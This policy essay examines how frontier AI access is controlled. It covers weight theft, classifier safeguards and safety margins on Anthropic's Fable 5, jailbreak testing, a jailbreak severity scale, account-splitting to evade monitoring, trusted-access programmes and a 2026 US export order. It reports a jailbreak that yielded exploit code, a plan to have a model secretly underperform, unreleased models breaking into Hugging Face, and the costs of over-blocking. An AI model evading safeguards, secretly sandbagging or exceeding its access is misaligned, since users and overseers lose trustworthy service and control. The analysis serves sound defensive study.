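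This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since an unnecessary round of testing costs a large developer little. It is less convincing for dangerous models below the threshold, because they never trigger the tests. European law partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, even if it took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. California's definition has no such exception, so a very efficient developer could match a regulated model and remain outside the law.

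How serious that is depends on the harm. If only the newest and largest models have the relevant ability, a compute threshold identifies the companies building them and gives officials some time to prepare. If a two-year-old model can already help someone cause the harm, the threshold will soon miss most of the developers who could build a model that capable.

### Users who never train anything

None of these controls would have stopped the people who misused Claude for espionage, extortion and weapons engineering. They queried a model that a legitimate company had built on legitimately acquired hardware, and some of them used stolen keys. They did not buy restricted chips or rent a training cluster.

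Their use of compute would not have attracted attention either. A thousand agent tasks of 10 million tokens each, on a model with 100 billion parameters, take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is a 10,000th of the threshold in the cloud example and far below any warning level. Even a user who ran downloaded weights on rented chips would look like an ordinary small customer. Lowering the threshold enough to include such people would mean investigating every business that runs a modest AI service.

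Early controls can still affect users indirectly. The European law requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of their models, which may lead them to strengthen safeguards or check their customers more carefully. A shortage of chips makes it more expensive to run a downloaded model on a large scale. A government that can identify the dozen or so companies that train frontier models knows whom to hold responsible for the terms on which everyone else gets access. All of this depends on those companies keeping control of their models.

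### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the entire cost of building it, including the failed experiments. They need only the hardware to run a copy, which costs at least $200,000 for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. They can also fine-tune the copy so that it stops refusing requests.

The weights are also easy to carry. A trillion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter takes up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over an hour. A theft may therefore be over before the developer's security staff have responded, whereas a training run lasts months and gives outsiders plenty of time to notice it.

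Defenders benefit from the fact that a model's files are far larger than the text it sends to users. A rack that produces 400,000 tokens a second, at four bytes per token, sends out only about 1.6 megabytes of text a second. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to that rate, a thief would need more than three and a half days to extract 500 gigabytes, and no legitimate answers could get through during that time. A thief who used only 1% of the traffic to avoid notice would need about a year. Anthropic announced limits on outgoing data in May 2025. Such limits do not help against an employee who can walk out with a drive, or an intruder who finds a copy on a less protected machine, so the developer also has to restrict how many copies exist and who can open them.

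States have the strongest reasons to steal a finished model, since they have skilled hackers and can afford the hardware to run it. Export controls may make theft more tempting, because a country that has trouble obtaining chips for training saves more by stealing a model, which needs far fewer chips to run than to train. Developers and governments that tighten the early controls therefore also have more reason to spend on security.

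In January 2025, the Biden administration created an American export control category for model weights as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration declined to enforce. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule removed the category along with most of the rest of the Diffusion Rule. The licence requirement would have applied to companies that moved weights abroad deliberately, but it would not have stopped thieves. The European duty to secure the model is more relevant to theft. California requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but lets them choose the level of protection.

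A stolen model remains as capable as it was when stolen, even after newer models overtake it. If the thief keeps the weights secret, one more organisation has the model, but if the thief publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, as happened after Meta's first LLaMA leaked.

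## What can a provider control when a model is queried?

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own machines can choose who queries the model, refuse particular requests and change these decisions later. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this arrangement its name and argues that a model is both information and a tool. A provider can let people use the tool without giving them the weights.

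Publishing a model with a part missing is a poor substitute for controlling how people query it. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to generate text. The model did not work without that code, but users who found a substitute online had a fully working chatbot. Shevlane concludes that withholding part of a model cannot prevent harmful uses while still allowing beneficial ones.

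Structured access needs rules about who may use the model and for what, which Shevlane calls use controls. A developer can build them into the model, for example by training it to refuse, or into the procedures around it, such as vetting customers. The developer also has to stop users from getting around these rules by retraining the model or building their own version. Hosting the model makes retraining much harder, because the user has no copy to retrain. In an early example, OpenAI required anyone who wanted to build applications on GPT-3 to get its approval and meet its safety standards.

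### Accounts and identity

Location is the crudest account control. OpenAI and Anthropic ban the use of their models in China, and Anthropic closes accounts created from unsupported countries. But a provider usually sees a network address and a means of payment, which are weak evidence of who the user is. When a US government order in June 2026 required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its two newest models, the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

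Resellers exploit the same weakness. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT. Such resellers advertise openly, take payment in yuan and forward each customer's request through accounts registered abroad, so the provider sees a paying customer in a permitted country.

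A provider learns more from identity checks, which OpenAI introduced for organisations in April 2025. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected that developers would have to show a government photo ID from a permitted country and prove their link to the organisation, and that each developer would be tied to only one organisation. An analyst quoted by IT Brew (2025) pointed out that this verifies the organisation, not its individual users.

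In 2026 Anthropic began checking individual users' identities, though only for some uses. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a user may have to photograph a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and take a live selfie. The company rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs. A contractor, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can consult them if a user appeals. The checks probably help mainly by making bans last longer, since a banned user who wants a new account would need a different document and a different person to take the selfie.

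Criminals can avoid the check by taking over an account that has already passed it. Chavanne (2026) reports in *Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert* that the identity company Okta found sellers offering access to models at 70% to 90% below the normal price. Most of this access comes from malware that steals API keys and session tokens, the small files that keep a browser logged in. A thief with a valid token can join a session that is already open without logging in. In one collection of data stolen from 5,871 computers in 162 countries, Okta found thousands of tokens that still worked, for many online services besides AI. Other sellers open fake accounts in bulk to collect free trial credit. One of these services, Poison Claude, had almost 900 active users when Okta's researchers looked.

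The legitimate customer pays for stolen access. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. Some buyers of stolen access are attackers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, describes an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen keys and is sold on criminal forums.

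Bans do less damage to this trade than they should. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider closes an account, according to 龙玥 in *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, a Chinese report on an interview with John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst. Hultquist's team has seen discounts of up to 97%, which would reduce Fable 5's list price of $50 per million output tokens to $1.50. An attacker can therefore pay much less than an honest customer while using an account in someone else's name.

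Account controls still stop people who won't deal with criminals, and they leave evidence for investigators. But they can't be the only barrier to a dangerous capability, so the provider also has to look at what users ask for.

### One model in two versions

Because users can write prompts that get around a model's trained refusals, providers add classifiers. These are smaller AI systems that check the request and the model's output and intervene if either looks dangerous. A developer can retrain a classifier in days or weeks without changing the main model.

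Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 relies on classifiers more heavily than any earlier public model. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model could find many software vulnerabilities and write the code to exploit them. On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two versions, Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that defend important software and infrastructure. Anthropic states that the two versions share the same underlying model and price and differ only in their safeguards.

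When someone sends Fable 5 a request, classifiers check whether it involves cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. If a classifier flags the request, an older, weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Mythos 5 lacks the cybersecurity block.

Fable 5 therefore has all of Mythos 5's hacking ability, and anyone who completely defeated the classifiers would in effect be using Mythos 5, the restricted model. The advantage is that Anthropic can move the boundary between public and restricted use at any time.

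For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | block everything |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | block, until Anthropic can limit access to known defenders |
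| Low-risk dual use | scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | allow much of it, block a large fraction |
| Benign | debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, studying captured malware | allow, apart from mistakes |

High-risk dual use is the difficult category. Penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission, ask a model for the same things as criminal hackers. The two differ only in identity and authorisation, which don't appear in the request.

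### The safety margin

No classifier separates harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, so the developer has to choose which mistakes to make more often. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this range of requests the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

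A wider margin blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 of every million requests are harmful. A narrow margin blocks 95 of them, along with 1% of the harmless requests, or about 10,000. A wider margin blocks 99 of them, along with 4% of the harmless requests, or about 40,000. Widening the margin therefore stops four more harmful requests and blocks about 30,000 more harmless ones, or 7,500 for each harmful request stopped. That tradeoff may be worthwhile if a missed request could help start an epidemic, and unreasonable if it could only help someone deface a website.

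With the fallback, a user whose harmless request falls within the safety margin still gets an answer from a model that was close to Anthropic's best a few weeks earlier, which is much better than a refusal. Anthropic can therefore justify a wider margin than a company whose classifiers end the conversation.

At launch, the classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they affected some users much more than others. Anthropic had blocked almost all biology, while a tax accountant would seldom have noticed the classifiers. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the release brought a response from the weaker model.

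Anthropic has since narrowed the margin. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier with expert advice, then retrained the classifier on new examples produced from those rules. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. People can now ask about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology. The successor that Anthropic released in September lets users look for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of the company's coding tool can expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

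These improvements in biology took two months, and Anthropic says that holding Fable 5 back until the classifiers were more precise would have delayed access for everyone else by weeks or months. Anthropic also had commercial reasons not to wait, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) connects the looser safeguards with the company's approaching stock market listing. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a smaller margin reflects a better classifier or a greater tolerance for risk, because both lead to fewer complaints.

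### How well do the classifiers hold?

Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. Another tester sent single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences, both with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none. However, Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test.

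These are good results, but a dozen people working full time would spend 1,000 hours in about two weeks, and criminals have had much longer. Single requests are also easier to judge than long tasks. Anthropic itself thinks that making any model completely resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible. It aims to make them so slow and expensive to find that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

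Within days of the release, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. In Anthropic's view, the researchers had entered the safety margin but had not reached anything dangerous. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and it admits that the new version flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. If every discovery leads to a wider block, legitimate users will have more harmless requests flagged because of other people's jailbreaks.

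Anthropic's plan to secretly give worse answers to people who seemed to be developing frontier language models caused more anger than any of the visible restrictions. Secrecy can make a restriction harder to evade, since an adversary who sees a notice knows to try a different wording. But researchers who measure a model's performance can't trust their results if the model may be secretly underperforming. After a day and a half of protest, Anthropic dropped the secrecy and sent such requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice. A critic of the original plan quoted by Fortune (2026) argued more broadly that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific and technological progress, an objection that also applies to visible restrictions.

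### Grading a jailbreak

Amazon's finding set off a dispute that lasted more than two weeks, partly because companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Output that speeds up experts scores highest. Output that an expert has to sort through to find what works scores lower.
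- Breadth is how many different targets or types of attack the technique works for.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with AI models a person needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

The total determines the jailbreak's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, which ranges from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Assessors may not lower the calculated level, but they may raise it, for example if a narrow, unreliable technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software.

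Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it shortly before that would have been severe, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

A rating can therefore fall without any change in the model or the technique, because other tools can now do the same things. This is sensible for deciding which problem to fix first, since blocking one route achieves little when attackers have others. It is a worse measure of overall danger, because if several companies release equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, each can rate its own jailbreaks as minor by pointing to the others. The Amazon finding would probably score at or near zero by this standard, which suits the company that wrote the draft. Such ratings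 would be more credible if they came from an independent assessor.

### After the answer

Checking requests one at a time misses a harmful project that someone has divided into innocent-looking parts. The Chinese espionage group that used Claude in 2025 divided its work this way, as did the cell in Yemen that wrote guidance software for rockets. Because the pattern may be visible only across many sessions or accounts, Anthropic requires customers of its most capable models to let it keep their traffic for 30 days, as it explains in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

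Suppose a monitoring system flags 1% of an ordinary customer's requests as mildly suspicious and 10% of an attacker's. One flagged request is almost worthless as evidence, but over 100 requests the ordinary customer will average one flag and the attacker ten. If the provider investigates every account with six or more, it will catch about 94% of such attackers and investigate about one ordinary customer in 2,000.

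Even at that low error rate, with a million ordinary customers and 100 attackers, investigators would have to pick out 94 attackers from more than 600 suspects. An attacker who spread the 100 requests evenly over 20 accounts would send only five from each, so no account could reach six. The provider would first have to discover that the accounts were linked. The calculation also assumes that all ordinary customers are equally likely to be flagged, but a professional penetration tester would look like an attacker every day.

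Anthropic's investigators work from automated alerts, tips from partners and public information. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, they review what the user did, identify the person or group if the evidence allows, ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the safeguards. For example, after studying the 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity, Anthropic updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk users. The company also passes information to the authorities and to other AI companies, and has promised the US government advance copies of its threat reports. Sharing is important because a banned user can otherwise open an account with a competitor the same day.

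Of the operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and described publicly, only one, a case of distillation, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. This is consistent with effective safeguards, but it is weak evidence for them, because Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of those months, Anthropic published only its most notable cases, and it may have failed to detect successful attackers.

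Retention also gives the provider a month of its customers' confidential work. Anthropic says it doesn't train on this data, records every time an employee looks at it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. These assurances were not enough for banks, hospitals and law firms, which may be legally barred from letting outsiders see certain information. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* adds that customers now have to consider whether the government might see data collected for safety.

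In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would let large customers keep their Claude logs in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of traffic and sends any alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate. No Anthropic employee reads the traffic or the alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the design reflects what a self-selected group of large buyers wanted.

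The arrangement works well for a bank whose keys have been stolen, because the bank wants to catch the thief. It is much weaker if the customer is the one misusing the model, because the alert goes to the people under suspicion. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no retention. By Anthropic's own reasoning, this will make it harder for the company to detect misuse spread over many sessions on those accounts.

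### Trusted access

If a penetration tester and an attacker differ only in who they are, a provider can verify customers' identities and relax the safeguards for those who pass, an approach called trusted access. It applies Shevlane's use controls to individual customers, so the provider can keep the public version strict without denying defenders the tools they need.

OpenAI runs the most elaborate programme for cybersecurity, under the name Daybreak. As OpenAI described it in late November 2026, it has two levels above the standard one:

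| Level | Who can apply | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | nobody needs to | normal safeguards |
| Blue | individuals over 18, companies, governments | fewer refusals on some models, but not on the newest |
| Red | approved businesses | fewer refusals on the newest models, and access to some specialised cyber models |

Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security expertise and the work they plan to do. Buying more of OpenAI's services does not guarantee approval. Members may use Daybreak only on systems they own or have permission to test, and may not resell it or build it into products for customers. The reduced refusals are off until an administrator enables them for particular people or projects.

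OpenAI has also tried to protect these accounts from theft. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since September individual members have had to log in with a physical security key as well as pass an identity check. A stolen password is therefore not enough to log in, but the requirement would not by itself stop a thief who has taken over an open session. For its GPT-6 Cyber model, OpenAI accepts requests only from an approved list of network addresses, which makes stolen credentials far less useful from any other address. The company concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect vetting to prevent all misuse.

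Anthropic's main programme, Project Glasswing, is smaller. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, it began with about 50 partners in April, and in June the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. If each of the 200 gave 100 employees access to the restricted model, 20,000 people would have it. At the earlier example's rate of one malicious person per million, the expected number of malicious users would be 0.02, compared with 1,000 among a billion members of the public. In a group this small, a provider worries more about stolen accounts than malicious users, because each account is worth far more to a criminal than an ordinary one.

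Similar programmes for biology have followed more slowly. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards adapted to research and development, but keeps the restrictions on hacking. It enrolled its first participants in September, in partnership with the US government. OpenAI has a trusted access programme for its biology model GPT-Rosalind, according to the news article *5 ways AI models are getting too risky*.

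Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose a system for specialised biological models, such as those that design proteins. They start from a technical limitation: software cannot reliably predict whether a new protein or DNA sequence would be dangerous, and a search for similarities to known pathogens misses anything truly new. They would therefore ask whether to trust the user, as banks do, in three tiers:

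1. A university, company or other research institution applies on the researcher's behalf, confirms who they are and what they plan to do, and takes responsibility for the vetting. The provider decides which institutions to trust, demanding more for riskier models, and rejects anyone on government sanctions lists.
2. The provider screens the model's output for resemblance to known pathogens and hazardous functions. A match prompts a person to compare it with the stated purpose. Sequences that resemble flu proteins are normal for someone developing a flu vaccine, but need explaining if the user claimed to be studying mitochondria.
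3. The provider watches for patterns over time that don't fit the declared research. A person has to review the evidence before the provider suspends anyone.

Providers would also share a list of people and institutions that have lost access, so that nobody on it could move to another service. An institution that repeatedly vouched for the wrong people could lose access for all its researchers.

The first tier would keep out an amateur with no laboratory. It would do much less to stop the working scientists in the biological misuse cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, because their institutions would probably have vouched for them. A government with a secret weapons programme would certainly vouch for its own staff. The scheme depends on the other two tiers to stop such people, and those tiers use the screening methods that Feldman and colleagues consider inadequate on their own.

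Vetting also excludes honest people. Feldman and colleagues propose letting institutions sponsor independent researchers, but a sponsor risks its own access and gains little, so many would refuse. Someone placed on a shared list by mistake would lose access to every service at once. In cybersecurity, a freelance researcher can apply for Daybreak Blue but not Daybreak Red, so they face standard safeguards on OpenAI's newest models. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, only American organisations could use it, although organisations in other countries also have software to defend.

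Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, list other losses from too much caution. Safety researchers often need deeper access than ordinary customers do, and delaying it does the most harm if today's models are still safe enough to study freely. Restrictions on fine-tuning could hurt speakers of languages that a model handles badly, because they have the most to gain from adapting it. A few companies would decide who benefits from AI. Shevlane had anticipated this last objection and replied that a company can hand access decisions to another body or accept regulation of them. Companies still decide most applications for access themselves.

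### Keeping a model internal

The strictest option is to let no outsider query the model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) describes debates inside the two companies, based on more than two dozen sources. Both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, while others think the companies should stop training new ones. Employees also said they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

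If a developer only uses a model internally, it avoids almost every problem with accounts and classifiers, but someone could still steal the model and staff could still misuse it. Internal use also doesn't help if the developer can't control the model. Mills notes that unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

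Keeping a model internal also limits who benefits from it. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years, and nobody outside the company could have used that model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes another unreleased model that Anthropic's staff were using heavily in August for coding, agent tasks and generating data. The company said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never means to release, so danger isn't the only reason for keeping a model internal. But if the best models speed up the development of the next ones, a company that keeps them to itself will pull further ahead of everyone else.

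Companies have found it hard to hold back a finished product for long. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it might pose critical cybersecurity risks. By late November, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra, with standard safeguards, among the models available to customers without special approval.

Some of Mills's sources favour a compromise in which outsiders get products built on a frontier model without open-ended access to the model itself. Anthropic already sells one such product, Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggest patches for a person to review. A product with a single function gives an attacker far fewer options than a chat window does, but an attacker could still submit open-source code that thousands of companies run and keep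 the list of flaws.

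## Should governments decide who may query a model?

A company that hosts its own model can cut off any user, so a government with legal power over the company can order it to. The US government did this in June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Congress, the White House and other governments have since been arguing about who should hold this power and under what rules.

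### The June 2026 order

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected defenders. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times, reports that Anthropic now needed a licence before it gave either model to any foreign person anywhere, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check nationality that quickly, so it turned both models off for everyone and left its older ones running.

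Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restriction was necessary. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest account of the government's case, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents alongside Anthropic's version. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a way around Fable 5's safeguards. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks considered the flaw serious enough to make a cyber weapon work, and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

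Anthropic considered the finding trivial. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt all new releases. Weaker models later matched Fable 5's results in Anthropic's tests, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale throughout.

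Anthropic ran that comparison itself and had a stake in the result. But Spencer Fane's lawyers note that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The comparison leaves one of the government's worries unanswered, because it covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained with their technique, and someone else might have obtained more. A gap in Fable 5's safeguards also matters more than the same gap in a weaker model's, because Fable 5 is better at hacking.

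The government lifted the order in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed organisations on an approved list to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and left the ban on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

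In exchange, Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. It separately promised government testers early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, with staff and computing power to help test them. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that the 30 June letter sets no criteria for reimposing them and provides no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

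### Was the order really about security?

Critics had reason to suspect other motives. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated when the Commerce Department issued its order. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

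Some of the evidence points the other way. Amazon had little to gain from a false alarm because it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, although it also develops its own models. The government also put pressure on a competitor of Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request that same month.

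Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He also confirmed that no other department had formally reviewed it. These statements do not establish the officials' motives, which would have mattered much less if they had applied a published test to every comparable model.

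### Why a query might count as an export

Export controls are easiest to understand when a crate of chips crosses a border. The Commerce Department had to take three further steps to apply them to someone typing a question into a chatbot:

1. The controls cover software and technical information as well as goods. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, makes the government's case on this point: a frontier model has both civilian and military uses, and the system exists to govern such things.
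2. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. An American company that hands controlled designs to a Canadian engineer in Seattle has, in law, exported them to Canada.
3. The department treated answering a query as a way of releasing the model's technology to the user.

On this reasoning, Anthropic would export Fable 5 to Canada whenever the engineer in Seattle asked it a question, even if the servers were also in Seattle.

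The department imposed the rule through an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it now needs a licence and takes effect at once, without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the rule. The first lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the second ground had some factual basis, given the models' reported abilities, but they know of no precedent for using it against all foreigners worldwide.

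The third step is the weakest. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that a user who sends a prompt gets text back and never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not, on its own, a release. Its rules on deemed exports also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Mayer Brown's lawyers note that the bureau's website still carries its old advisory opinions exempting cloud services from export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have that power.

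The government could reply that a competitor can copy a model by training on enough of its answers, so access eventually gives away the technology. But the rules already exclude object code, despite the chance that someone will laboriously reconstruct a program from it, and this counts against the argument.

A more promising theory is that the answers themselves are the export. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and a model's answers can contain such information. Just Security gives the example of a user in a restricted country who gets an American model to write code for a missile guidance system without ever obtaining the weights. But this theory justifies blocking only answers that contain controlled information, and most do not. To justify banning a foreign accountant from asking about a spreadsheet, the government would have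 to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate such requests from requests for controlled information, which was what the two sides disagreed about.

On 18 June four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the consultation process that the law on emerging technologies requires. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and who would decide when to restore access. Five days later an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The department withdrew the order a week after that, which made the case much less urgent but left the legal question unresolved. Even the 26 June letter that eased the ban did not abandon the theory. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions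 Remain* notes that Lutnick expressly exempted the approved organisations from the licence for deemed exports, as if they would otherwise have needed one.

Companies would find such a rule hard to obey. Many businesses build a model into their own software, where employees may use it without knowing. Greenberg Traurig's lawyers warn that controls on foreign nationals can apply to this hidden use. An American company whose sales software sends text to Fable 5 in the background would have to know the nationality of every employee and contractor who uses that software.

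### A voluntary framework with a threat behind it

Ten days before the order, on 2 June, President Trump had taken a much gentler approach by signing an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between AI developers and the government. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, it gave a group of agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to design classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help officials choose those partners. The executive order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, adds that it directed agencies to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry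 would find and patch software vulnerabilities together.

There is a case for keeping the tests secret, since publishing them would reveal what American intelligence agencies worry about and let developers train their models to do well on them. But Ropes & Gray's lawyers point out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will be covered. Foreign developers would also have to hand their models to an American spy agency.

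The government has kept its testing framework secret, as well as the tests themselves. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that week that lawmakers had attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described it as a de facto licensing system and asked which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

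Under the voluntary system, OpenAI gave officials a preview of GPT-5.6 when it launched the model in late June, and told them which partners would get it first. The company called this a short-term step towards a wider release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not "optimal". No law required OpenAI to cooperate, but it had just seen Anthropic lose two products overnight. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next company to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

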